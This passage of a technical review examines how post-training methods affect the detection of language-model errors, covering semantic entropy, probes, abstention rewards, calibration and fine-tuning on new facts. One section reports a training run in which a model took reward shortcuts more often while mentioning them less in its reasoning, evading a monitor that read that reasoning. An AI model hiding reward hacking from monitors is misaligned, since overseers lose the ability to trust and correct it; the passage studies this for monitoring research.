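The amount of repetition also depends on how the answers are grouped. When Liu had a second model judge which answers imply each other, as is usual for semantic entropy, all the answers shared a single meaning for only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% when grouped by wording. Semantic entropy still scored just 0.50 to 0.51, which Liu takes as evidence that better clustering can't help when answers are uniform. But more than 90% of the questions had several clusters under this method, so collapse to a single meaning can't explain most of the failure. A more likely cause is that the second model put paraphrases of the same answer into different clusters,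 as Liu also observed. This would give many right answers a high entropy.

Repetition also depends on answer length. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 32% to 8%, partly because longer texts overlap less in wording. With 200-token answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, semantic entropy reached 0.639. Developers who ask for very short answers therefore have more reason to worry about repetition than those who allow a few sentences.

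### Which training stage reduces variety

Liu attributes the repeated wrong answers to direct preference optimization (DPO), based on two model families with public versions from each training stage. Zephyr was built on Mistral-7B, and Tulu 3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu 3's last step also included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Family | Measure | Base | After SFT | After preference training |
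|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Questions with a single group | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Zephyr | Average number of groups | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | Questions with a single group | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Tulu 3 | Average number of groups | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

These effects are far too small to explain the jump to 28.5% in Qwen3-14B. Out of 200 questions, the Zephyr figures amount to three after supervised fine-tuning and eight after DPO. The average number of groups fell by about as much in the first stage as in the second, and in Tulu 3 it rose again after preference training. Liu could not repeat the test on Qwen3-14B because its developer has not published a version with supervised fine-tuning alone.

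Other measurements also suggest that supervised fine-tuning lowers entropy. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at the first token of the answer and found that entropy had already dropped by 37.1% after supervised fine-tuning. When Liu averaged over all tokens, DPO looked like the main cause, because Zephyr's entropy fell from 1.175 to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.776 after DPO.

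*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* offers a better test because it follows two versions of Olmo 3 trained in the same stages on different data. The researchers sampled 16 answers per question and estimated the effective number of distinct answers. On TruthfulQA, the base model averaged 3.8 distinct answers by this measure. In the version trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning cut this to 1.8, and DPO cut it further to 1.5. In the version trained to answer directly, supervised fine-tuning cut it only to 3.4, and DPO then cut it to 2.0.

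Either stage can therefore cause most of the loss of variety. The paper links the difference to the training data, since all the supervised examples for the reasoning version came from two models, while the direct-answer version learned from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because the direct-answer version started from the reasoning version's supervised checkpoint and so had to regain variety that earlier training had removed.

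When the researchers counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the decline in variety remained on mathematics problems, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a programming test. The rest came from the removal of wrong answers, which does not make monitoring harder. On TruthfulQA, however, taking the most common of the 16 answers gave slightly lower accuracy than taking a single answer, even for the base model. Some misconceptions were evidently the model's most common answer before post-training began.

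*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) casts doubt on Liu's view that training weakens the link between token entropy and variety of meaning. In a regression that predicted variety of meaning from token entropy, the slope was 0.562 for base models and 2.059 for fine-tuned ones, so variety of meaning depended more strongly on token entropy after fine-tuning. Answers were not marked right or wrong in this analysis, so it can't show which signal finds errors better.

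### Self-consistent errors

Developers need to know whether other monitors can catch repeated errors, whatever the cause. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the model's most likely answer to each question, then sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

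They then built two test sets for each model, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with the same number of inconsistent errors, and paired both with equal numbers of right answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral) and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ. The probe was a small neural network that read the hidden state at the last token.

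| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.754 | 0.563 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 | 0.42 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.909 | 0.807 | 0.10 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 | 0.14 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. If every wrong answer scores 0, then $w = 1$ and the formula reduces to $r/2$, which can't exceed 0.5. The fall for token probabilities is also unsurprising, since a model that gives the same answer 16 times usually assigns that answer a high probability.

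The result for probes is more informative, because a probe doesn't compare samples and this one was trained on the kind of error it had to detect. It still lost about 0.10. Tan and colleagues conclude that self-consistent errors are harder to tell from right answers even in the hidden states. One plausible reason is that a model recalls a learned falsehood in much the same way as a fact, which would leave the probe with little to detect. The paper does not test this or establish whether such errors come from misconceptions in the training text or from supervised training.

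A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore gave each question and answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two probes' scores. This raised average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864. Part of the gain probably came from the second model's greater knowledge. In one comparison, 3-billion-parameter models raised AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while a 70-billion-parameter model raised it to 0.879.

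Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. On SciQ, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. All these models were post-trained, so the trend doesn't show the effect of preference training. But a similar shift in the error mix would lower a monitor's AUROC even if no single error became harder to detect. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 20 of them self-consistent, and semantic entropy has the average AUROCs in the table. Its overall AUROC is then 0.2 × 0.463 + 0.8 × 0.882 = 0.80. If training removes 60 of the inconsistent errors and changes nothing else, half of the remaining 40 are self-consistent and AUROC drops to 0.67.

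### Training models to vary their answers

If repetition hides errors, a developer could train the model to repeat itself less. Li, Dai and Li (2026) tried this in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*. They had found that Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same wrong answer ten times for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

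The researchers used two training methods, separately and together. In varied SFT, the model trained on several paraphrases of the right answer to each question. In varied DPO, it trained to prefer a list of differently worded answers to a list of near-copies. Both methods encourage varied wording while keeping the meaning fixed. The hope is that the model will rephrase the correct answer if it has learned it, and otherwise give answers that differ in meaning.

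One example shows the intended effect. When asked what colour the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50 (white), the original model answered "Orange" all nine times. After varied training, its answers included deep blue, black and gold, and silver and white. The model was still wrong, but its answers disagreed, so semantic entropy could flag the error.

The table shows the results on TriviaQA, including ordinary supervised fine-tuning for comparison. AUROC is for semantic entropy.

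| Model | Measure | Original | Ordinary SFT | Varied SFT | Varied DPO | Varied SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | 66.3% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 69.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | AUROC | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 69.3% | 55.5% | 60.8% | 69.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AUROC | 0.732 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.839 |
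| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 58.8% | 48.0% | 51.8% | 58.8% | 52.8% |

Varied SFT improved detection in all three models but lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Ordinary SFT lowered it even more, so the loss seems to come from supervised training on these examples rather than from the paraphrases. Varied DPO improved detection without lowering accuracy. On SQuAD and NQ-Open (questions from Google users), the varied methods changed accuracy by at most about three points.

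Ordinary SFT, without the added variety, produced about half of the largest improvement in detection. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, AUROC was 0.712 for the original models, 0.736 after ordinary SFT, 0.749 after varied SFT, 0.746 after varied DPO and 0.761 after both varied SFT and varied DPO.

Li and colleagues also measured the share of errors missed when the cutoff was set to let 80% of right answers pass. On NQ-Open, the original model missed 33.7% of errors and the model with varied SFT missed 19.0%. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. Varied SFT also raised the entropy of right answers, so a developer who kept the old cutoff would get more false alarms. Some right answers also became clumsier. When asked what electrolysis splits into oxygen and hydrogen, one model answered "Water" before varied SFT and "Water electrolyte pair" afterward.

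Sampling at a higher temperature is a simpler way to get varied answers without changing the weights. At a temperature of 1.0, the fine-tuned models still had a higher AUROC than the originals, by 0.002 to 0.164. But the paper reports only the best fine-tuned version for each comparison, so a developer who had to choose one in advance should expect a smaller advantage.

A developer could also avoid the loss of accuracy by keeping the original model for answers and using the fine-tuned one only to compute semantic entropy. Li and colleagues tested this on the same three models and three datasets. It beat the original model's semantic entropy in four of the nine combinations, including all three with Qwen2.5, and did worse in the other five.

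## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

Preference training rewards answers that people or other models rate highly. For mathematics and code, developers now commonly use a more direct reward, because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program scores each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

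### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering correctly, its expected reward is $p$ if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so even a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns more on average than an abstention. Guessing still earns more if everything that isn't right gets −1 instead of 0, because a guess then earns $2p - 1$ on average and an abstention earns −1.

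*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a three-way reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right still earns $2p - 1$ on average, but this now beats abstaining only if $p$ is above one half.

They trained with GRPO, a method that compares each attempt with the others on the same question. If $G$ attempts earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

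$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)},$$

and training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage. Take two attempts, one an abstention and the other a wrong answer. With a right-or-wrong reward they earn the same, so the model learns nothing from the pair. With the three-way reward they earn 0 and −1, which gives the abstention an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. In larger groups, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones.

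The table shows results on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, when the models had no documents to consult. The abstention rates are what remains after subtracting the percentages of right and wrong answers from 100%.

| Model | Further training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | SFT | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.0% |
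| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SFT | 24.3% | 75.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Right-or-wrong reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Three-way reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

Ordinary SFT eliminated abstention because every training example contained an answer. The right-or-wrong reward had almost the same effect. In Llama, abstentions fell by 15.4 percentage points, while right answers rose by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7. An "I don't know" is the simplest warning a user can get, and wrong answers seem to have replaced most of those that disappeared.

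Repeated sampling did not restore abstentions as a warning sign. Before the extra training, choosing the most common response from several attempts reduced wrong answers and increased both right answers and abstentions. After SFT or training with the right-or-wrong reward, abstentions stayed near zero no matter how many attempts the researchers sampled.

With the three-way reward, the share of Llama's answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 30%. But models trained this way also withheld some answers they could have got right. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, Qwen abstained about 91% of the time and got 3.6% right, compared with 13.2% under the right-or-wrong reward. The right-or-wrong reward did less damage when the models could consult documents. Llama's abstentions on CRAG again almost disappeared, from 7.7% to 0.2%, but its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 39.5%.

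### Adding confidence to the reward

Instead of encouraging abstention, a developer can let the model guess and reward it for stating how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer $y$ and used the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{y \equiv y^*} - \bigl(q - \mathbb{1}_{y \equiv y^*}\bigr)^2,$$

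where the indicator $\mathbb{1}_{y \equiv y^*}$ is 1 if $y$ matches the correct answer $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score for a single answer. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = 2pq - q^2,$$

which is highest when $q = p$. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.04 on average if the model states 20% confidence, and −0.6 if it states 100%.

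At $q = p$ the expected reward is $p^2$, so it is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would get 0. Training could then teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose.

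Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments, one on HotpotQA and one on mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers removed. They compared the new reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and also tried other ways of scoring answers from the model trained with the ordinary reward.

| Training | Source of confidence | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Mathematics: ECE |
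|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Stated | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Stated | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Linear probe, last layer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | Second fine-tuned model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Reward with confidence term | Stated | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.10 |

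The confidence term lowered ECE to 0.03 and 0.10 and barely reduced accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA, compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward, and 72.7% in mathematics, compared with 72.9%. It also improved ranking, so stated confidence went from close to useless for finding errors in the base model to moderately good after training.

According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but in these experiments it did so only on new kinds of question. On those, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. ECE fell on the tasks used in training, but that improvement was of little use to a monitor. On HotpotQA, it fell because the model got more questions right. The model trained with the ordinary reward still got 37% of the questions wrong, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the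 same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

Yet the same model's errors on HotpotQA were detectable from the average probability of its answer tokens. This signal had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest in the column, although its ECE was nearly as bad as that of stated confidence. In mathematics, the signal was close to chance. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final answer. Final-answer token probabilities are therefore a poor monitor when most of the reasoning comes before the answer. They did not report this signal or a probe for the base model, so we can't tell from these results whether reinforcement learning made either worse.

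The improvement came mainly from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing an analysis. On new kinds of question, however, its ECE was 0.21 after training on HotpotQA and 0.25 after training on mathematics. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward, but has the model state its confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

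### Falling token entropy

Monitors based on token entropy face another problem, because entropy usually drops sharply early in this kind of training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found this in many runs in which developers took no steps to prevent it. They fitted the relation

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $R$ is the model's performance, $H$ is its token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The model in effect trades entropy for performance, and when entropy reaches 0, performance can rise no further than $b - a$.

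How entropy changes depends on which tokens training reinforces. When an attempt succeeds, reinforcing tokens that were already likely concentrates the probabilities further, while reinforcing unlikely ones spreads them out. Cui and colleagues measured this balance as the covariance between a token's probability and the change training makes to its score. The covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

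In one run logged in *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. An entropy cutoff for flagging possible mistakes, if chosen before such a run, would probably flag far fewer answers afterward. Lowering the cutoff would help only if entropy still differed between right and wrong answers.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that larger falls in entropy were associated with worse calibration. A model with low entropy can still perform well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early in training, and the resulting 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71% of the competition problems in MATH500. If its entropy was as low on the 29% it got wrong as it was in training, token entropy could have done little to identify those mistakes.

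### Probes on mathematical reasoning

Hidden states might still reveal errors when stated confidence and token entropy do not. Yuan, Su and colleagues tested this in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), using nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved MATH500 problems step by step, and a linear probe took the hidden state at the last token of the written solution, or trace, as input. The researchers trained the probes on 100 problems and chose the best layer by cross-validation (repeatedly training on four fifths of the problems and testing on the rest). They then tested five of the models on 200 other problems.

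| Model | AUROC, 100 problems (cross-validated) | AUROC, 200 other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The probe's 0.95 comes from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, by far the best of the five on new problems. The comparisons for this model did not include semantic agreement, but a simpler check of whether five attempts reached the same answer scored 0.823, and stated confidence scored 0.674. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave wrong traces an average of 4.55, nearly as high as the 4.87 it gave right ones. The probe still separated most of the wrong traces from the right ones.

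Only the DeepSeek model was connected to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and only indirectly. The paper calls it "RL-distilled", meaning that it learned by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning. The paper classes the other eight as standard models. The study doesn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show how that training affects a probe.

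Other results in the paper suggest caution about the 0.95. In a smaller test of the same 3-billion-parameter model on 89 problems, a probe on the full trace scored only 0.80. The 72-billion-parameter model had the highest cross-validated score, 0.977, but it solved just 33% of the problems, half the rate of the 14-billion-parameter version. Many of its traces may have hit the length limit, and a probe could easily detect an unfinished solution.

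The probes may also partly detect hard problems instead of wrong solutions. To check, Yuan and colleagues sampled five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces got clearly higher error scores in three of the four standard models tested this way. In the DeepSeek model, wrong traces scored slightly lower than right ones, though only 14 problems had both. When the probe was used to choose among 12 attempts by the 3-billion-parameter model, 62% of the chosen answers were correct, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. A monitor that detects hard problems is useful for deciding which answers to check, but less useful for telling a good solution from a bad one.

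Probes trained on mathematics did little better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on ARC itself reached only 0.54 and 0.69 on new ARC questions. Much of the weakness on ARC, at least for the smaller model, therefore had a cause other than poor transfer.

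In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison on two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and 8B. Their probe reached 0.81 on both, but a classifier that used only features of the written text, such as how often the model checked or revised its work, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Yuan and colleagues had found a much larger gap, 0.79 to 0.59, but their text classifier used only the words of the first step. In long reasoning traces, most of what the probe detects also seems to be available in the text.

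The probe's miss rate also depended on the kind of error. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 47% of errors that another attempt would have fixed, 81% of errors where a single step ruined an otherwise recoverable solution, and a similar share of errors on problems the model could hardly ever solve. If reinforcement learning mostly removes errors that another attempt would have fixed, such a probe will miss a larger share of the remaining errors, even if training leaves the hidden states almost unchanged.

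### Training pressure on written reasoning

Written reasoning contains many clues, so developers also monitor it directly, for example by searching for passages where a model discusses a shortcut that would earn the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about what can happen when training also acts on the written reasoning. Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

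During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that looked for mentions could have caught at most 89% of shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the frequency of mentions stayed about the same, which is evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

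Here training made the monitor itself less informative. Training that acts on the reasoning can teach a model to take fewer shortcuts or merely to mention them less, and this model learned to mention them less. Refitting a monitor that reads only the reasoning can't recover the missing mentions, but the solutions still contained enough evidence for Google to count the shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention.

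A probe on hidden states doesn't depend on what the model writes about the shortcut. The network has to compute the shortcut to take it, so its hidden states may retain a trace that never reaches the text. Google's figures don't test this, and the same training could also change how the hidden states represent the shortcut, leaving a frozen probe out of date. This advantage would disappear if developers used the probe's score as a training penalty, because the model could then lower the score without giving up the shortcut.

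## Fine-tuning on familiar facts and on new ones

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce reference answers, some of which it could already give and some of which contain facts it never learned. Training on familiar answers tends to make the model overconfident, and training on new facts can make it get questions wrong that it used to get right.

### Why training on known answers raises confidence

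Supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, another name for the log loss used to train base models. If $z_k$ is the network's score for token $k$, $p_k$ is the resulting probability and $y$ is the right token, the loss at one position is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$, and the first term adds −1 for the right token only. Together they give

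$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k,$$

where the target $t_k$ is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient.

If the model already gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1, its most likely answer is right, so accuracy on this question can't improve. But the gradient is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 for the right token's score and 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 for the alternative's, so training still raises the right token's score and lowers the alternative's. If each step changed the scores by the size of the gradient, the right token's probability would be 0.917 after one step and 0.99 after about 45. Real training changes the weights instead of the scores, so the steps differ in size, but the gradient still reaches zero only at a probability of 1.

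The model uses the same weights to answer every question, so training that widens the gap between the top score and the rest on familiar questions can also widen it on similar new questions, including those the model gets wrong. With an unfamiliar fact, the right token might start at a probability of 0.05, which makes the gradient −0.95. Training then has to change the model's answer before it can make the model confident in the new one.

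Fine-tuning can make a model overconfident even though log loss is lowest when predicted probabilities match real frequencies. Each training question always has the same reference answer, so the matching probability for that answer is 1. The model is right less often on new questions, so a probability of 1 is too high for them.

### Calibration with known and unknown examples

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether familiar data has this effect. They sorted training examples with SliCK, a method that Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* The model gets each question ten times, each time after a different set of four worked examples. For each set, it gives its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers. Wang and colleagues called an example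 known if all ten of the most likely answers were right, and unknown if none of the 170 were.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six mixtures of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The share of known examples went from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, while the total number of examples stayed the same. ECE was lowest with only unknown examples, rose when 20% were known, and kept rising with the known share. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. Calibration also worsened as the known share rose on two other question sets, in three other models and under full fine-tuning.

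The training curves fit the gradient argument. With known data, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown data the two rose together. The model trained on known data ended with average confidence above 85% in both its right and wrong answers. After 600 steps its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown data. The paper discusses these figures in terms of detecting unfamiliar questions, but the gap it describes is between right and wrong answers. Compared with unknown data, known data thus seems to have hurt both calibration and the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Without an AUROC from before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether fine-tuning made either model's errors harder to detect.

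If a model never picks the right option in 170 attempts at a multiple-choice question, the question counts as "unknown", but the model probably has a firm preference for a wrong option. A model that simply didn't know the answer would sometimes pick the right one by chance. Training on such questions therefore corrects confident mistakes, which could improve calibration for reasons unrelated to new knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared on medical questions that the researchers had rewritten to require free-text answers.

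Deleting familiar examples is not a reliable remedy. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset, ARC-Challenge, and worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead kept all the data and developed CogCalib, which limits confidence only on familiar examples. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + I\,\alpha\,L_{\text{cal}},$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $L_{\text{cal}}$ is a penalty on confidence and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The switch $I$ is 1 for known examples and 0 for the rest. Sampling 170 answers at every step would take too long, so CogCalib treats an example as known if its log loss is below a threshold, which it updates during training. This agreed with SliCK on about 99% of multiple-choice examples and 84% of open-ended ones.

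CogCalib reduced ECE on Llama 3 8B by 57% on average compared with standard fine-tuning. One version of CogCalib uses label smoothing (explained below) as its penalty, and the other penalises low entropy. The table shows results for models trained only on OpenBookQA.

| Test | Standard SFT | SFT with temperature scaling | CogCalib, label smoothing | CogCalib, entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
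| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.073 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| MMLU business | 0.184 | 0.161 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| MMLU culture | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.103 | 0.035 |
| MMLU history | 0.192 | 0.174 | 0.121 | 0.063 |
| MMLU psychology | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.095 |

The improvement carried over to subjects the model had not trained on, and accuracy stayed about the same. Temperature scaling helped much less, and it can make calibration worse when the questions change. For a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, which requires free-text answers, a temperature fitted on that dataset raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.127 to 0.407. CogCalib with label smoothing had an ECE of 0.054 in the same test.

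### New facts and false answers

Unfamiliar examples may be better for calibration, but they can also add errors. Gekhman and colleagues gave the first controlled evidence of this in 2024, using Google's PaLM 2-S base model and simple questions about people, places and works. They varied the share of fine-tuning data made up of facts that were new to the model, then tested it on other questions that it could answer only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

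The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it picked up the known ones. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. The damage came with longer training. A linear fit to the results gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|},$$

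where $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned to answer as in the training data, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. Learning unknown facts thus cost about as much accuracy as learning from known ones gained.

When a model was fine-tuned only on facts it did not know, its overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes through the data. Its accuracy on facts it had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training only on known facts barely changed either accuracy. The best training examples were facts that the model got right with some prompts but not others. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

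Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that learning new facts made three more models less accurate on facts they already knew. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When the model trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended at about 85% after training on both kinds of facts, compared with 95% to 97% after training only on known ones.

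The two papers explain the damage differently. In the 2024 experiments, learning where places are also increased errors on unrelated questions, such as who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues argue that new facts mostly interfere with similar old ones. They taught the model the countries of made-up places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers. A million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more similar to real ones in the model's hidden states.

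The model knew equally little about both kinds of place, so it should have developed a general habit of guessing in both cases. This is strong evidence for interference, but the experiment covered only one kind of question, and a guessing habit could still add to the damage on other kinds.

To prevent damage from interference, Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalised later versions for moving their output probabilities away from the copy's. With this method, called self-distillation, the model learned almost as many new facts as with standard fine-tuning and lost only about 2 points on old ones. LoRA did not offer similar protection, although it limits how the weights can change. On the Alpaca instructions, accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard fine-tuning and 1.7 with self-distillation.

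None of these tests measured the model's confidence in the false answers. In Kaplan and colleagues' mathematical account, the model forgets a fact when a wrong answer's score rises above the right answer's, and it first forgets the facts for which the two scores were closest. Just after the change the scores are still close, so token entropy should be high and could flag many of the new errors. Further training might widen the gap again, which would lower the entropy and make the errors harder to detect this way. Kaplan and colleagues also suggest that the network may still store some of the forgotten facts, which a probe on hidden states could then detect.

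### Matching the training data to what the model knows

Developers can also remove unfamiliar facts from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on 3,468 conversations from OpenAssistant, using the base version of Qwen3 4B. The most effective, Recall Rewrite, splits each reference answer into claims, turns each factual claim into five questions and samples two answers to each question from the base model. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. Another model then rewrites the reference answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About a fifth of the factual claims were unknown.

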